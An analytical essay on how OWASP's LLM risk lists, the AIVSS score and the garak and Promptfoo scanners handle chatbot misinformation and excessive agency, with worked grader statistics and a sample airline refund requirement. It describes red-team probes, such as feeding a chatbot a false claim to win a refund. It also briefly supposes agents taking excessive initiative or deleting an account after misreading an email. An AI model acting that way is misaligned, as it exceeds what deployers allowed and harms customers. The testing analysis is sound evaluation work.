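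OWASP also publishes a much larger mapping, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. That makes up to 1,275 pairings of a vulnerability with a framework. PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* reproduces an earlier version, which used the 2025 LLM list and included SOC 2, the basis of audit reports that software companies often show to customers. Keeping so many links accurate is a lot of work. Whoever does it decides which controls are close enough to count, but even the closest control doesn't contain the shop's returns policy.

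### How AIVSS scores a failure without an attacker

AIVSS rates how severe a problem is. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and adds points for features of an AI agent that could make the damage worse. In version 0.8, OWASP calculates the score as

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of the assessor's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. *T* is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the vulnerability is only theoretical. *M* reduces the score for good safeguards, ranging from 1.00 with weak or no safeguards to 0.67 with strong ones.

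None of the ten risks that OWASP scores is called misinformation. The closest example is an attacker who gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of only 2.1, because the impact is low, and a factor sum of 6.5. With no safeguards, the result is

2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1.

The rating rises from "low" to "high". OWASP takes such a jump to mean that the main risk comes from how the company has deployed the agent, and recommends reducing its autonomy, tools or memory. That would limit the harm from false output, but would not make the output more accurate.

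If the assistant gives the same inaccurate results with no attacker, none of the three values of *T* fits. If the assessor keeps the CVSS score of 2.1 and chooses 0.50, because nobody has exploited anything, the total is 4.7, or "medium". Choosing 1.00 instead, because the failure is already happening to customers, gives 7.2, or "high". The choice could affect how much testing the assistant gets before release, since OWASP suggests that a committee decide this using both the scores and its own judgment.

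OWASP does score one failure that needs no attacker, a programming mistake that leaves gaps in the logs of several agents. It rates the mistake 8.3, using 0.97 for *T* as in all its examples, although the scenario has no exploit. With 0.50, the score would be 6.8 and the rating would drop from "high" to "medium". To complete the CVSS part, OWASP puts an innocent user in the attacker's place, reasoning that a standard user can trigger the actions that the agents fail to log.

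The CVSS score itself is a bigger problem for misinformation, because it measures losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An assessor who thinks that a wrong returns policy involves none of these would have to enter zero. For an agent with the same factor sum of 6.5, the formula would still give

10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3.

The agent gets a "medium" rating even though it has no vulnerability in the CVSS sense. OWASP presumably doesn't want the formula used this way, since it is meant for vulnerabilities. But the alternative is to call the wrong answer a small loss of integrity, which stretches the meaning of "integrity".

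OWASP itself warns against reading much into the decimals. It advises users to compare severity bands and never to average scores, and it calls the 0.67 limit on safeguards provisional. AIVSS can only help a company decide how seriously to take a false answer, and the company needs a different tool to find false answers.

### What two testing tools measure

NVIDIA maintains garak, a free tool that sends prompts to a model and examines the answers. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes the aim as finding out whether an LLM can fail "in a way we don't want", which leaves the developers to decide much of what counts as failure. Promptfoo, another open-source tool, tests models in the same way, and both can organise their results by OWASP category.

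NVIDIA lists three groups of garak tests, which it calls probes, under misinformation and hallucination. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* recommends its "hallucination" and "overreliance" tests for misinformation and several others for excessive agency.

| Test | What it measures | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| garak, "misleading" | Whether the model supports false claims | The developers' selection of false claims |
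| garak, "snowball" | Whether the model gets hard questions wrong, such as whether a large number is prime | Facts that the developers can establish in advance |
| garak, "packagehallucination" | Whether the model's code uses software packages that don't exist | Lists of published packages |
| Promptfoo, "hallucination" | Whether the model fulfils requests based on something inaccurate | The tool, which generates the requests |
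| Promptfoo, "overreliance" | Whether the model accepts a user's false assumptions and acts on them | The tool's prompts and grader |
| Promptfoo, "excessive-agency" | Whether the model takes too much initiative or misunderstands what it can do | The grader's idea of too much |

None of these tests is designed to detect whether the shop's chatbot gives the wrong returns policy. Promptfoo's hallucination test might include a question about a loyalty scheme that the shop has never had. The chatbot would pass by saying that the scheme doesn't exist, even if it wrongly told the next customer that coats could be returned after 90 days.

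Promptfoo acknowledges this limit. To test particular facts, it recommends a separate feature in which users write questions with known correct answers. It also lets users write their own grader, a plain-language instruction for judging the output. The shop could write, "The answer must say that returns close after 30 days." That would be a good test, but the shop would have supplied all the facts it checks against.

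Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* has a similar gap. To test for misinformation, it recommends a stress test "against hallucination benchmarks", which are collections of questions with agreed answers. A benchmark about history and science may show whether one model makes up more answers than another, but it won't test whether a model gives the right price for a coat.

Promptfoo's meaning of "overreliance" is almost the reverse of OWASP's. OWASP used the word for people or systems that trust a model too much, whereas Promptfoo tests whether the model trusts the user too much. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived and the chatbot issues a refund, the chatbot fails Promptfoo's test. The result is useful, but it doesn't show whether customers check what the chatbot tells them. Measuring that requires experiments with people, not just an automatic scan. A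 company that shows a buyer a pass for "overreliance" may therefore unintentionally mislead them.

Promptfoo's excessive agency test measures something different from the OWASP entry. Promptfoo describes the fault as a model "taking excessive initiative", while OWASP is mostly concerned with what the developer has allowed the model to do. A mailbox assistant with an unnecessary ability to send email would therefore pass Promptfoo's test if it behaved well on every prompt. Promptfoo's set of tests for excessive agency also includes one on access control, which is closer to OWASP's meaning.

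One mistake can also count several times. Promptfoo includes its overreliance test in its sets for data poisoning, excessive agency and misinformation, so a chatbot that accepts a customer's false claim could get a bad mark under all three headings in the same report. A buyer might conclude that the chatbot has three problems. Promptfoo's *OWASP Agentic AI* also uses the test for scams that exploit people's trust in agents.

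The numbering can also cause mistakes because it changes between editions. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor's guide, warns anyone who tied a test suite or security questionnaire to the 2025 numbers that those numbers now refer to different risks. Misinformation was LLM09 in 2025 and is LLM07 in 2026. Promptfoo's guide still uses the 2025 numbers, under which LLM07 is system prompt leakage. A buyer who asks for the LLM07 result, meaning misinformation, could receive a pass from a system prompt leakage test, and neither side might notice.

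Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to idvorkin-ai-tools' *Promptfoo*, a page of notes on developer tools. A company that tests an OpenAI model with Promptfoo's standard prompts would therefore depend on one supplier for both the model and the tests. Because the code is open, users can inspect the tests or write their own, but a buyer who sees only the final report can't.

### A compliant chatbot that fails

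Suppose the shop writes 200 questions with reference answers and sets a limit of 5% false answers, or 10. The chatbot gives eight false answers, or 4%, so it is within the limit.

The shop uses another model as the grader so that it doesn't have to read 200 answers after every update. The grader catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 3% of true ones.

| | Answers | Share flagged | Expected flags |
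|---|---|---|---|
| False | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| True | 192 | 3% | 5.8 |
| Total | 200 | | 13.0 |

The grader flags about 13 answers and the shop allows 10, so the chatbot fails. The grader isn't especially inaccurate, but true answers outnumber false ones 24 to 1, so even with a low rate of false alarms it flags almost as many true answers as false ones.

If *p* is the share of answers that are false, the grader flags an average of 0.90*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) of all answers. The flagged share stays within 5% only if *p* is below about 2.3%. By applying its limit to flagged answers instead of false ones, the shop has cut the permitted error rate by more than half, probably without realising it.

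There are two fairly easy remedies. One is to work out how many flags a chatbot at the limit would get. With 10 false answers and 190 true ones, that is 9 + 5.7 = 14.7, so the shop could allow 14 flags instead of 10. The other is to have an employee read the flagged answers and count only the real mistakes, which should take a few minutes. This second remedy makes the test slightly too lenient, because the employee never sees the false answers that the grader misses. A chatbot that gave 11 false answers would still pass about two times in three.

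The chatbot can also fail the test by chance. Suppose its long-run error rate is 4% and the grader is perfect. On a fresh set of 200 questions, it would give more than 10 false answers about 18% of the time. A shop that ran the test after every weekly update would see a failure every five or six weeks on average, even if the chatbot never got worse.

The result can also depend on the choice of questions. Suppose the chatbot gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong and 20% of trick questions. With 170 ordinary questions and 30 trick ones, it would average 7.7 mistakes and usually pass. With 140 and 60, it would average 13.4 and usually fail. Red-teaming tools are weighted towards trick questions, so their failure rates are a poor measure of how often an ordinary customer gets a wrong answer.

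### A different answer key

The grader's 90% and 3% figures depend on someone already knowing which answers are false. This is easy for most of the shop's questions, because the shop sets its own prices and opening hours. But suppose six of the 200 questions ask whether a customer can return a faulty coat after 60 days. The chatbot answers no each time, because the shop's returns page gives a 30-day limit for all returns.

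If the shop takes its reference answers from that page, all six of the chatbot's answers are correct. If a lawyer writes the reference answers instead, and consumer law gives customers longer to return faulty goods, the same six answers are false. The table uses the corrected limit of 14 flags, so the grader's false alarms do not cause the difference.

| Source of the reference answers | False answers | Within the 5% limit? | Expected flags | Within 14 flags? |
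|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's returns page | 8 (4%) | Yes | 13 | Yes |
| Consumer law | 14 (7%) | No | 18 | No |

A better grader wouldn't settle which answers to use, because it would only apply the chosen ones more consistently. The lawyer's answers are clearly better here, since the shop can't change the law by writing a returns page. But the shop's developer may never have thought to ask a lawyer, and the report will show only that the chatbot passed.

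### Who asks for the result

OWASP describes the 2026 LLM list as a guide, not a standard. It was more explicit in the 2021 edition of its older list for web applications, which it called primarily an awareness document and told anyone using it as a standard to treat as a bare minimum. It also noted that the list documents risks, which are not always easy to test for. This warning applies to misinformation at least as well as to anything on the web list.

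OWASP has made its LLM work easier to use for compliance. According to OWASP (2025), in early 2024 the project began to produce material, including a governance checklist, for compliance officers and security chiefs. OWASP presents the crosswalk as a way to turn its guidance into compliance programmes. It also suggests that auditors use AIVSS, and has published a mapping between AIVSS and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

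Others drop the distinction between a guide and a standard. CyberSaint, which sells compliance software, calls the LLM and agentic lists "security standards" and says teams use them to document AI risk for auditors and boards. State of AI calls the 2025 list the "de facto" standard for securing AI applications. Respan's warning about questionnaires suggests some buyers have put OWASP's numbers into the forms they send to suppliers. Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell, so it may exaggerate how often buyers ask. But a supplier that gets such a questionnaire will have to answer it, whatever OWASP intended.

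OWASP also helps buyers find products through a guide that matches security tools to the risks on its lists. Scott Clinton of the GenAI Security Project told ReversingLabs that the guide is "free of vendor bias". Promptfoo mentions on its website that OWASP has listed it as a security solution. Buyers can learn from a listing that a tool is relevant to a risk, but not whether its test for misinformation would find the mistakes that matter to them.

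Among public bodies, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre goes furthest in treating one of these categories as an ordinary security fault. It calls overreliance "a vulnerability" that occurs when people or systems trust an LLM's output "without appropriate checks". The guidance is undated, but its wording resembles OWASP's 2023 entry, so the centre may have kept that older category, although it could have chosen the term independently.

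The centre's guidance is advice rather than a purchasing rule, and it handles the missing standard sensibly by telling each organisation to define which uses are safe and which are high-risk. Its examples are drafting generic text for safer uses, and legal decisions, staffing decisions and changes to security settings for riskier ones. An auditor could check whether a company has defined these uses and whether someone reviews the riskier outputs, but it would be harder to decide whether those reviews are "appropriate".

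Engineers can also build the categories into their development process. Amazon Web Services' *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, part of a sample project, tells users to give every LLM security risk exactly one OWASP code, with extra references for risks that span several categories. OWASP has classified software packages invented by an LLM in three different ways since 2023, so an engineer has to choose a main code for them. If the company uses that code to decide which test to run, the choice affects what it finds.

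A buyer who asks only "Do you test for misinformation?" may learn little. The supplier of the shop's chatbot could run garak's test for invented software packages, get a perfect score because the chatbot never writes code, and truthfully answer yes. The buyer would learn more by asking for the test questions and reference answers, or by sending 50 of its own questions about coats, refunds and delivery times and having someone who knows the policy read the replies.

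## Whose norms the categories carry and who should set them

A buyer can see from a supplier's reference answers which standard the chatbot met, but may still question what gave the supplier, or OWASP, the right to set it. A critic could argue that security practitioners should not judge medical or political questions, and that calling false output a security risk makes such judgments look technical.

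Few people have put this objection to OWASP in print. Harang objected to the misinformation entry's place on the list, but did not question whose idea of truth it relies on. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) make the closest published argument in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, where they write that taxonomies of AI harms tend to "reflect the goals and biases of their creators" and often overlook what the wider public needs. They are referring to taxonomies from bodies such as the OECD, NIST and Microsoft, and do not include OWASP's list in their comparison.

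Papers on AI safety and AI security are mostly about how the two fields fit together. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, want AI risk management to take both perspectives into account, while Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want clearer boundaries between them. Neither view settles who should decide what counts as a false or harmful answer.

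### Uncertainty "where there is none"

The objection is strongest against one phrase in OWASP's 2025 misinformation entry, which faults chatbots for suggesting uncertainty about health questions "where there is none". This complaint is sometimes fair. If a chatbot tells a patient that doctors are still debating whether homeopathy cures leukaemia, it is wrong, and the patient could die.

But someone has to judge how settled a question is, and medical opinion sometimes settles on the wrong answer. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until the age of three. The LEAP trial, published in 2015, found that eating peanuts early greatly reduced the risk of peanut allergy in high-risk infants, and American guidelines now recommend it. A tester in 2005 who used the academy's advice as the reference answer would have marked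 a chatbot wrong for expressing a doubt that turned out to be right.

Two testers checking whether a model invented a software package will get the same result if they look up the name in the same repository at the same moment, whatever they think of the model or its maker. To judge an answer to a medical question, they first have to agree whose opinion counts and how much dissent amounts to uncertainty. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists reject a treatment and five still prescribe it. "Doctors disagree about this" is literally true but would mislead most patients, while "doctors reject this" is slightly false but would guide them better.

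The chatbot could instead report that 19 in 20 specialists advise against the treatment. Specialists have been surveyed on few questions, but a chatbot can often name the body that gives the advice. "The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends avoiding peanuts" was true in 2005, even though the advice was bad. A tester can check such a statement without knowing anything about allergies. Citing a body reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer still has to choose the academy over some other body.

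The objection also applies to only part of the entry. OWASP's other examples include invented court cases and software libraries that don't exist, which hardly anyone would defend as a matter of opinion. The objection applies better to the words "incomplete" and "misleading" in the 2026 definition, and to a sentence in the 2025 entry that names biases in training data as a cause of misinformation. People disagree about what is biased at least as much as they disagree about medicine.

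### What a vote of practitioners can settle

Hundreds of volunteers, most of them from the security industry, decided what went on OWASP's list. Patients, airline passengers and teachers have to live with the chatbots but had no vote in that capacity. Some of the volunteers' employers also sell products that address the risks on the list. In September 2026, OWASP announced the new edition together with new sponsors, including the AI security company WitnessAI. In the same release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, said that the rise of excessive agency showed companies "where to start".

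This doesn't show that sponsors influenced the ranking. Bargury may well be right, and people who work on a problem all day are the most likely both to understand it and to sell something for it. But vendors gain from broad categories, because more customers then count as having the problem, so readers can reasonably discount the industry's enthusiasm.

OWASP's defenders argue, with good reason, that it doesn't need a mandate because it cannot force anyone to do anything. Its members voted on which risks deserve attention, a matter of priorities rather than a factual question such as whether a treatment works. Similarly, an insurers' association can call fire a leading danger to warehouses without any authority to write building regulations.

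This reply is weaker when a buyer puts the list into a contract, because the supplier must then satisfy categories it had no part in choosing. But the buyer chose to include the list and could have written different terms. The mandate objection therefore applies mainly to the few places where OWASP seems to supply an answer itself, as with "where there is none".

Abercrombie and colleagues tried a more open way of writing categories. More than 25 volunteers of various backgrounds and nationalities answered a public call in 2023. They drew on over 1,500 recorded incidents and issues, and on human rights charters such as the UN's Universal Declaration. Outside experts and members of the public reviewed the drafts. The volunteers also labelled incidents individually, then revised the definitions where their labels differed. The resulting taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

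OWASP could repeat the labelling exercise with little effort to find out which entries people interpret differently. The charters are a better source of norms than a vote in one industry, because governments have publicly adopted them. But no charter specifies how long a shop must accept returns, and people who answer an open call are no more elected than OWASP's volunteers. Labellers may also agree only because they have similar backgrounds, so revising a definition until everyone agrees could just preserve the assumptions they share.

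### Whether a security label closes debate

Securitization theory gives critics a way to argue that the word "security" does harm by itself. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set the theory out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), a book on international relations. They treat calling something a security matter as an act with consequences, which succeeds in stages:

1. Someone with authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a culture.
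2. The audience accepts the claim.
3. This lets the speaker take emergency measures that the normal rules would forbid.

For example, a government might declare that immigration threatens the nation's survival and use that claim to suspend asylum hearings. People who would normally have debated the policy in parliament no longer get the chance. Buzan and his co-authors generally see this as a failure of ordinary politics and would rather return issues to normal debate.

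OWASP's misinformation entry fits this theory badly. OWASP called misinformation a "core vulnerability" in 2025, but the losses it described were security breaches, lawsuits and damaged reputations, which most companies survive. It now ranks misinformation seventh out of ten, which is low for an existential threat. The recommended measures include training users and labelling AI output, which companies can do without suspending their normal rules. Buyers may accept OWASP's authority, which would meet the condition about the audience, but the theory also requires the other conditions.

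A later version of the theory fits better. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum adapt it to computer security. One pattern they describe is "technification", which requires no emergency. People present an issue as a matter for technical experts and assume that the experts' goals are politically neutral.

A city council's chatbot might tell residents that a plan to close some streets to cars will reduce asthma, and an automatic test might flag the answer as misinformation. If a councillor had called the answer false, people would have expected an argument about the evidence. But when the answer is recorded as a failed security test, the council's IT department may change it within days without telling any councillor.

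The label can also start a debate, because a security team that has to write the reference answer may be the first to notice that nobody on the council has decided what the evidence supports. Governments can also use the word "security" to exclude contested norms. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. There seems to be no published evidence on whether OWASP's categories end debates more often than they start them. A researcher could investigate by asking companies who last challenged their reference answers and whether anything changed.

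### Misinformation and the AI Action Plan

Norms also change with governments, which is a problem for a company that has built its tests around official guidance. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ..." (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents). OWASP links its entries to the NIST framework.

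The White House's AI Action Plan calls for removing references to misinformation from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but there may be none to remove. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. NIST's 2024 volume on generative AI does mention them, under information integrity, so the White House may have meant that document.

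NIST has not moved quickly to change its AI risk management framework. In February 2026, industry groups wrote to its parent, the Commerce Department, which was preparing what they called "targeted modifications", and asked it to preserve the framework's core structure. Business Software Alliance's *Industry Groups* lists ten signatories, including associations of carmakers, banks and technology companies. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they valued the framework as a voluntary "common language", and their argument concerned its structure rather than the word "misinformation".

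In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page cited the White House's instruction and described a revised version as "in progress". That summer, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered the 2023 text and listed the 2024 volume on generative AI. Companies can therefore keep using both, but they do not know how NIST intends to change the framework.

The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that deployers who rely on NIST's framework may have to supplement it themselves to keep protecting against the risks NIST removes. OWASP's mapping appendix could cause a related problem because it cites a fixed version of each framework. A compliance officer who followed a link after the revision could rely on text that NIST had withdrawn.

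The plan still leaves the government judging what is true, though. It recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommends that NIST's AI centre evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Testers need a standard to decide whether a system is "objective", just as they do for "misinformation", so the plan replaces one value-laden category with another for developers who sell to the government.

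Wrong answers also remain part of NIST's work under other names. The same plan directed NIST to work on AI incident response, and the agency held a workshop on it in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of the resulting report, covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. MeriTalk explains the distinction by noting that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, a recent executive order tells agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence".)

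OWASP uses "misinformation" to mean false or misleading information that a company's own software gives its users, such as an airline chatbot stating the wrong refund deadline. Whether that answer is wrong doesn't depend on which administration is in office. The political risk comes mostly from the word itself, which many Americans associate with arguments over what social media companies should take down. A plainer title, such as "False or unsupported output", would keep the category out of many of those arguments.

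### Leaving the standard to the deployer

Defenders can answer most of these objections by arguing that the entries mainly recommend a process. For example, OWASP's 2025 controls specify "trusted" sources but leave the deployer to choose them.

This makes OWASP's position easier to defend but its entry less useful. Suppose a company that sells fish-oil capsules builds a chatbot that uses the company's own brochures as its trusted source. The chatbot tells customers that the capsules cure arthritis and cites the brochure accurately. An employee checks the answers against the brochure, and the company adds a warning that AI can make mistakes. The company has followed the process, but its chatbot is still giving false medical advice. The entry does little for the customer if OWASP leaves the choice of source to the company, but OWASP would be setting a norm if it ruled out the brochures.

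The law often settles which norms apply. Many countries prohibit false health claims in advertising, even when the seller's own documents support them, and a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. OWASP can therefore tell deployers to meet the legal standard wherever there is one, without having to decide for itself which claims are false.

Regulators with a legal mandate are also writing standards for AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, has a supervisory framework (OCC, 2026) for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in areas such as lending, fraud detection and customer service. Its 16 components include human control, testing, documentation and the risks of relying on vendors. The first is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". A bank that has written down what its chatbot is for has done part of what OWASP's entries on excessive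 agency and misinformation require.

Laws differ between countries, and many false statements are legal. If a chatbot gives a pupil the wrong date for the French Revolution, the error is probably legal, but the school still has to decide how many such errors it will accept.

Defenders can also argue that leaving misinformation off the list would be a choice too. This is partly right. A chatbot asked about a disputed treatment will respond somehow, even if only by refusing, so somebody's norm applies. Without an entry, that norm will often come from the company that trained the model, and the deployer may never look at it. But OWASP's list has only ten entries, so leaving a risk off doesn't imply that OWASP considers it harmless.

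### Four ways to change the entries

OWASP could name the missing control instead of the harm, as Harang did when he proposed renaming excessive agency after least privilege. Misinformation might become "Failure to verify output before use". Developers would then know what to do, and testers could inspect the system for the check. Harang gave similar advice on the rest of the 2025 list, where he wanted each entry's title to fit the threat and its mitigations to fit the title.

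For misinformation, though, a new title would remove the contested word, but people would still disagree about what to verify the output against. The fish-oil company would pass because it verifies every answer against its brochure.

OWASP could instead require deployers to state their standard. The fish-oil company could still choose a bad one, but if it had to publish the sentence "Our health answers follow our own brochures", customers would know where the answers came from and a regulator would know what to examine. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre already recommends linking answers to their sources so that readers can open them. A published standard would let outsiders check the choice of source as well as the answer.

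The statement would have to be specific enough for a stranger to mark answers by it. "The assistant follows reputable medical sources" would not do. A company could find out by giving two people the statement and the same 50 answers to mark separately. Suppose the results are:

| | Second marker passes | Second marker fails |
|---|---|---|
| First marker passes | 42 | 3 |
| First marker fails | 3 | 2 |

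The markers agree on 44 answers, or 88%, which sounds good. But each passes 90% of the answers, so they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% even if they marked at random. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The company would learn more from the table, which shows that the markers agreed on only two of the eight answers that at least one of them failed. Either the statement is too vague or one of the markers misread it, and the company should find out which before it uses the statement to test anything.

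The easiest change would be to label the entries that need no attacker. The label would keep readers from mistaking OWASP's medical chatbot for an attack scenario, and would remind companies to include doctors or lawyers in testing as well as people who think like attackers.

OWASP would do better to mark individual scenarios than whole entries, because most entries cover cases both with and without an attacker. The misinformation entry includes an attacker who registers a package name that a model invented, and the 2026 wording of the prompt injection entry includes an innocent user. OWASP would also do better to add a second label for scenarios where the deployer has to supply a standard, because some failures without an attacker, such as unnecessary permissions, are not in dispute.

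The most drastic remedy is a separate safety list. NIST already keeps safety and security apart to some extent. On 9 November 2026, it published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). OWASP also already publishes its agentic list separately.

A safety list could attract people who know about medicine, education or consumer rights, and moving the entry there would free a place in the security top ten. The main drawback is that the entry would probably have fewer readers. A security team that has to answer a questionnaire about the top ten may never open a second document, and many small companies have no one else to read it. Some cases would also belong on both lists, such as an agent that deletes an account because it misread an email. The mandate problem would remain, because somebody would still have to choose who writes the safety list.

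Putting two parts in one document, as NIST is considering for its incident-response guidance, would probably lose fewer readers. But the shop, the hospital and the airline would still have to say what counts as a correct answer, so this arrangement works best with a requirement to state the standard.

### A refund requirement for an airline chatbot

An airline can state its standard precisely. OWASP's 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, refers to "incorrect, incomplete, unsupported, or misleading information". For questions about refunds and bereavement fares, the airline could replace that wording with this requirement:

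1. Every answer must agree with the airline's published refund rules in force when the customer asks.
2. The answer must include every condition that decides whether this customer qualifies, and must link to the rule.
3. If the rules do not settle the question, the chatbot must say so and pass the customer to an employee.
4. The airline must keep a record of each answer and the version of the rules that applied.

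An "incorrect" answer is now one that contradicts the rules, and an "unsupported" answer is one with no rule behind it. "Incomplete" becomes testable too, by checking whether the answer omits a rule that would change the result for this customer. Most misleading answers about refunds fail these tests because they leave out a condition or hint at an exception that doesn't exist.

Suppose the published rules offer a reduced fare after the death of a parent, child, sibling or grandparent, if the customer applies before travelling and sends proof of death. A tester could ask:

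| Question or test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I apply after my trip?" | No, with a link to the rule | Yes, within 90 days |
| "My grandfather died. Can I get the fare?" | Yes, if you apply before travelling and send proof | Yes, we're sorry for your loss |
| "Your check-in staff said I could apply afterwards. Is that right?" | No, with a link and an offer to contact an employee | Yes, if they told you so |
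| "My stepfather died. Do I qualify?" | The rules don't say, so an employee will decide | A confident yes or no |
| The tester adds cousins to a test copy of the rules, then asks about a cousin | Yes, with the same conditions | No, cousins don't qualify |

The last test shows whether the chatbot reads the current rules or repeats what it learned earlier. The stepfather question exposes a gap in the rules themselves, which the airline can close by adding two words.

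Two testers should reach the same verdict on nearly all such questions, even if one of them thinks the airline should be more generous to grieving families. That tester can raise the objection with the airline, which is responsible for its rules. A lawyer still has to check that the rules are legal, and the airline has to choose a pass mark. The airline would also have to write similar requirements for baggage and delays, but it has a limited number of policies to cover.

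### Health and political assistants

The same method fails for a general health assistant. Suppose its developer replaces "the airline's published refund rules" with "published medical guidelines", and a 45-year-old woman asks whether she should have a mammogram. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended in 2024 that women have one every two years from the age of 40. Britain's National Health Service normally sends women their first invitation between the ages of 50 and 53. Whether the assistant says yes or no, it contradicts a respectable guideline.

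The developer could require the LLM to follow the guideline of the user's country. That would settle which country's guideline to use, but the ordinary guideline may not apply to the woman if her mother and sister both had breast cancer, and she may not think to mention that. While the airline could list every condition that decides whether a customer gets the fare, no developer can list every fact about a patient that might change a doctor's advice, so nobody could say in advance when an answer is complete.

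The rule about passing the customer to an employee also doesn't work for a health assistant. Airlines rarely get a refund question that their rules don't cover, but people often ask a health assistant things like "Why have I been so tired since March?" No guideline settles that, so an assistant that followed the rule would send most of its users to a doctor and be of little use. As the advice on peanuts showed, an assistant can also follow a guideline and still give bad advice. An airline's rule about who may have a discount can't be mistaken in that way, because the airline decides who gets it.

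Parts of a health assistant can still have a requirement like the airline's. The developer could require that any dose for a common painkiller match the official label, that the assistant name the guideline it relies on, and that a user who describes crushing chest pain be told to call an ambulance. Testers could check all of these. These requirements would cover only some conversations, and a developer who reported a pass should say which ones.

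People disagree even about which sources a political assistant should use, and no published rule answers "Is immigration too high?" The developer could have the assistant decline all such questions, and a tester could easily check that it did, but people would then argue about which questions it should decline. For example, someone who asks whether an election was stolen may think a refusal cowardly if the courts have examined and rejected the claim.

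A tester could instead check for consistency by asking the assistant to make the best case for each of two opposing parties and comparing the length and tone of the answers. This would catch an assistant that argues readily for one party and reluctantly for the other, but it can't determine whether the two deserve the same treatment. If one party wants to abolish elections, many people would consider an even-handed answer biased.

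If a government published a versioned set of official answers to every political question, any two testers would give an assistant the same mark. Their agreement would not show that the answers were impartial. If the Chinese Communist Party wrote them, for example, the Chinese models that the White House wants NIST to examine for party talking points might do very well.
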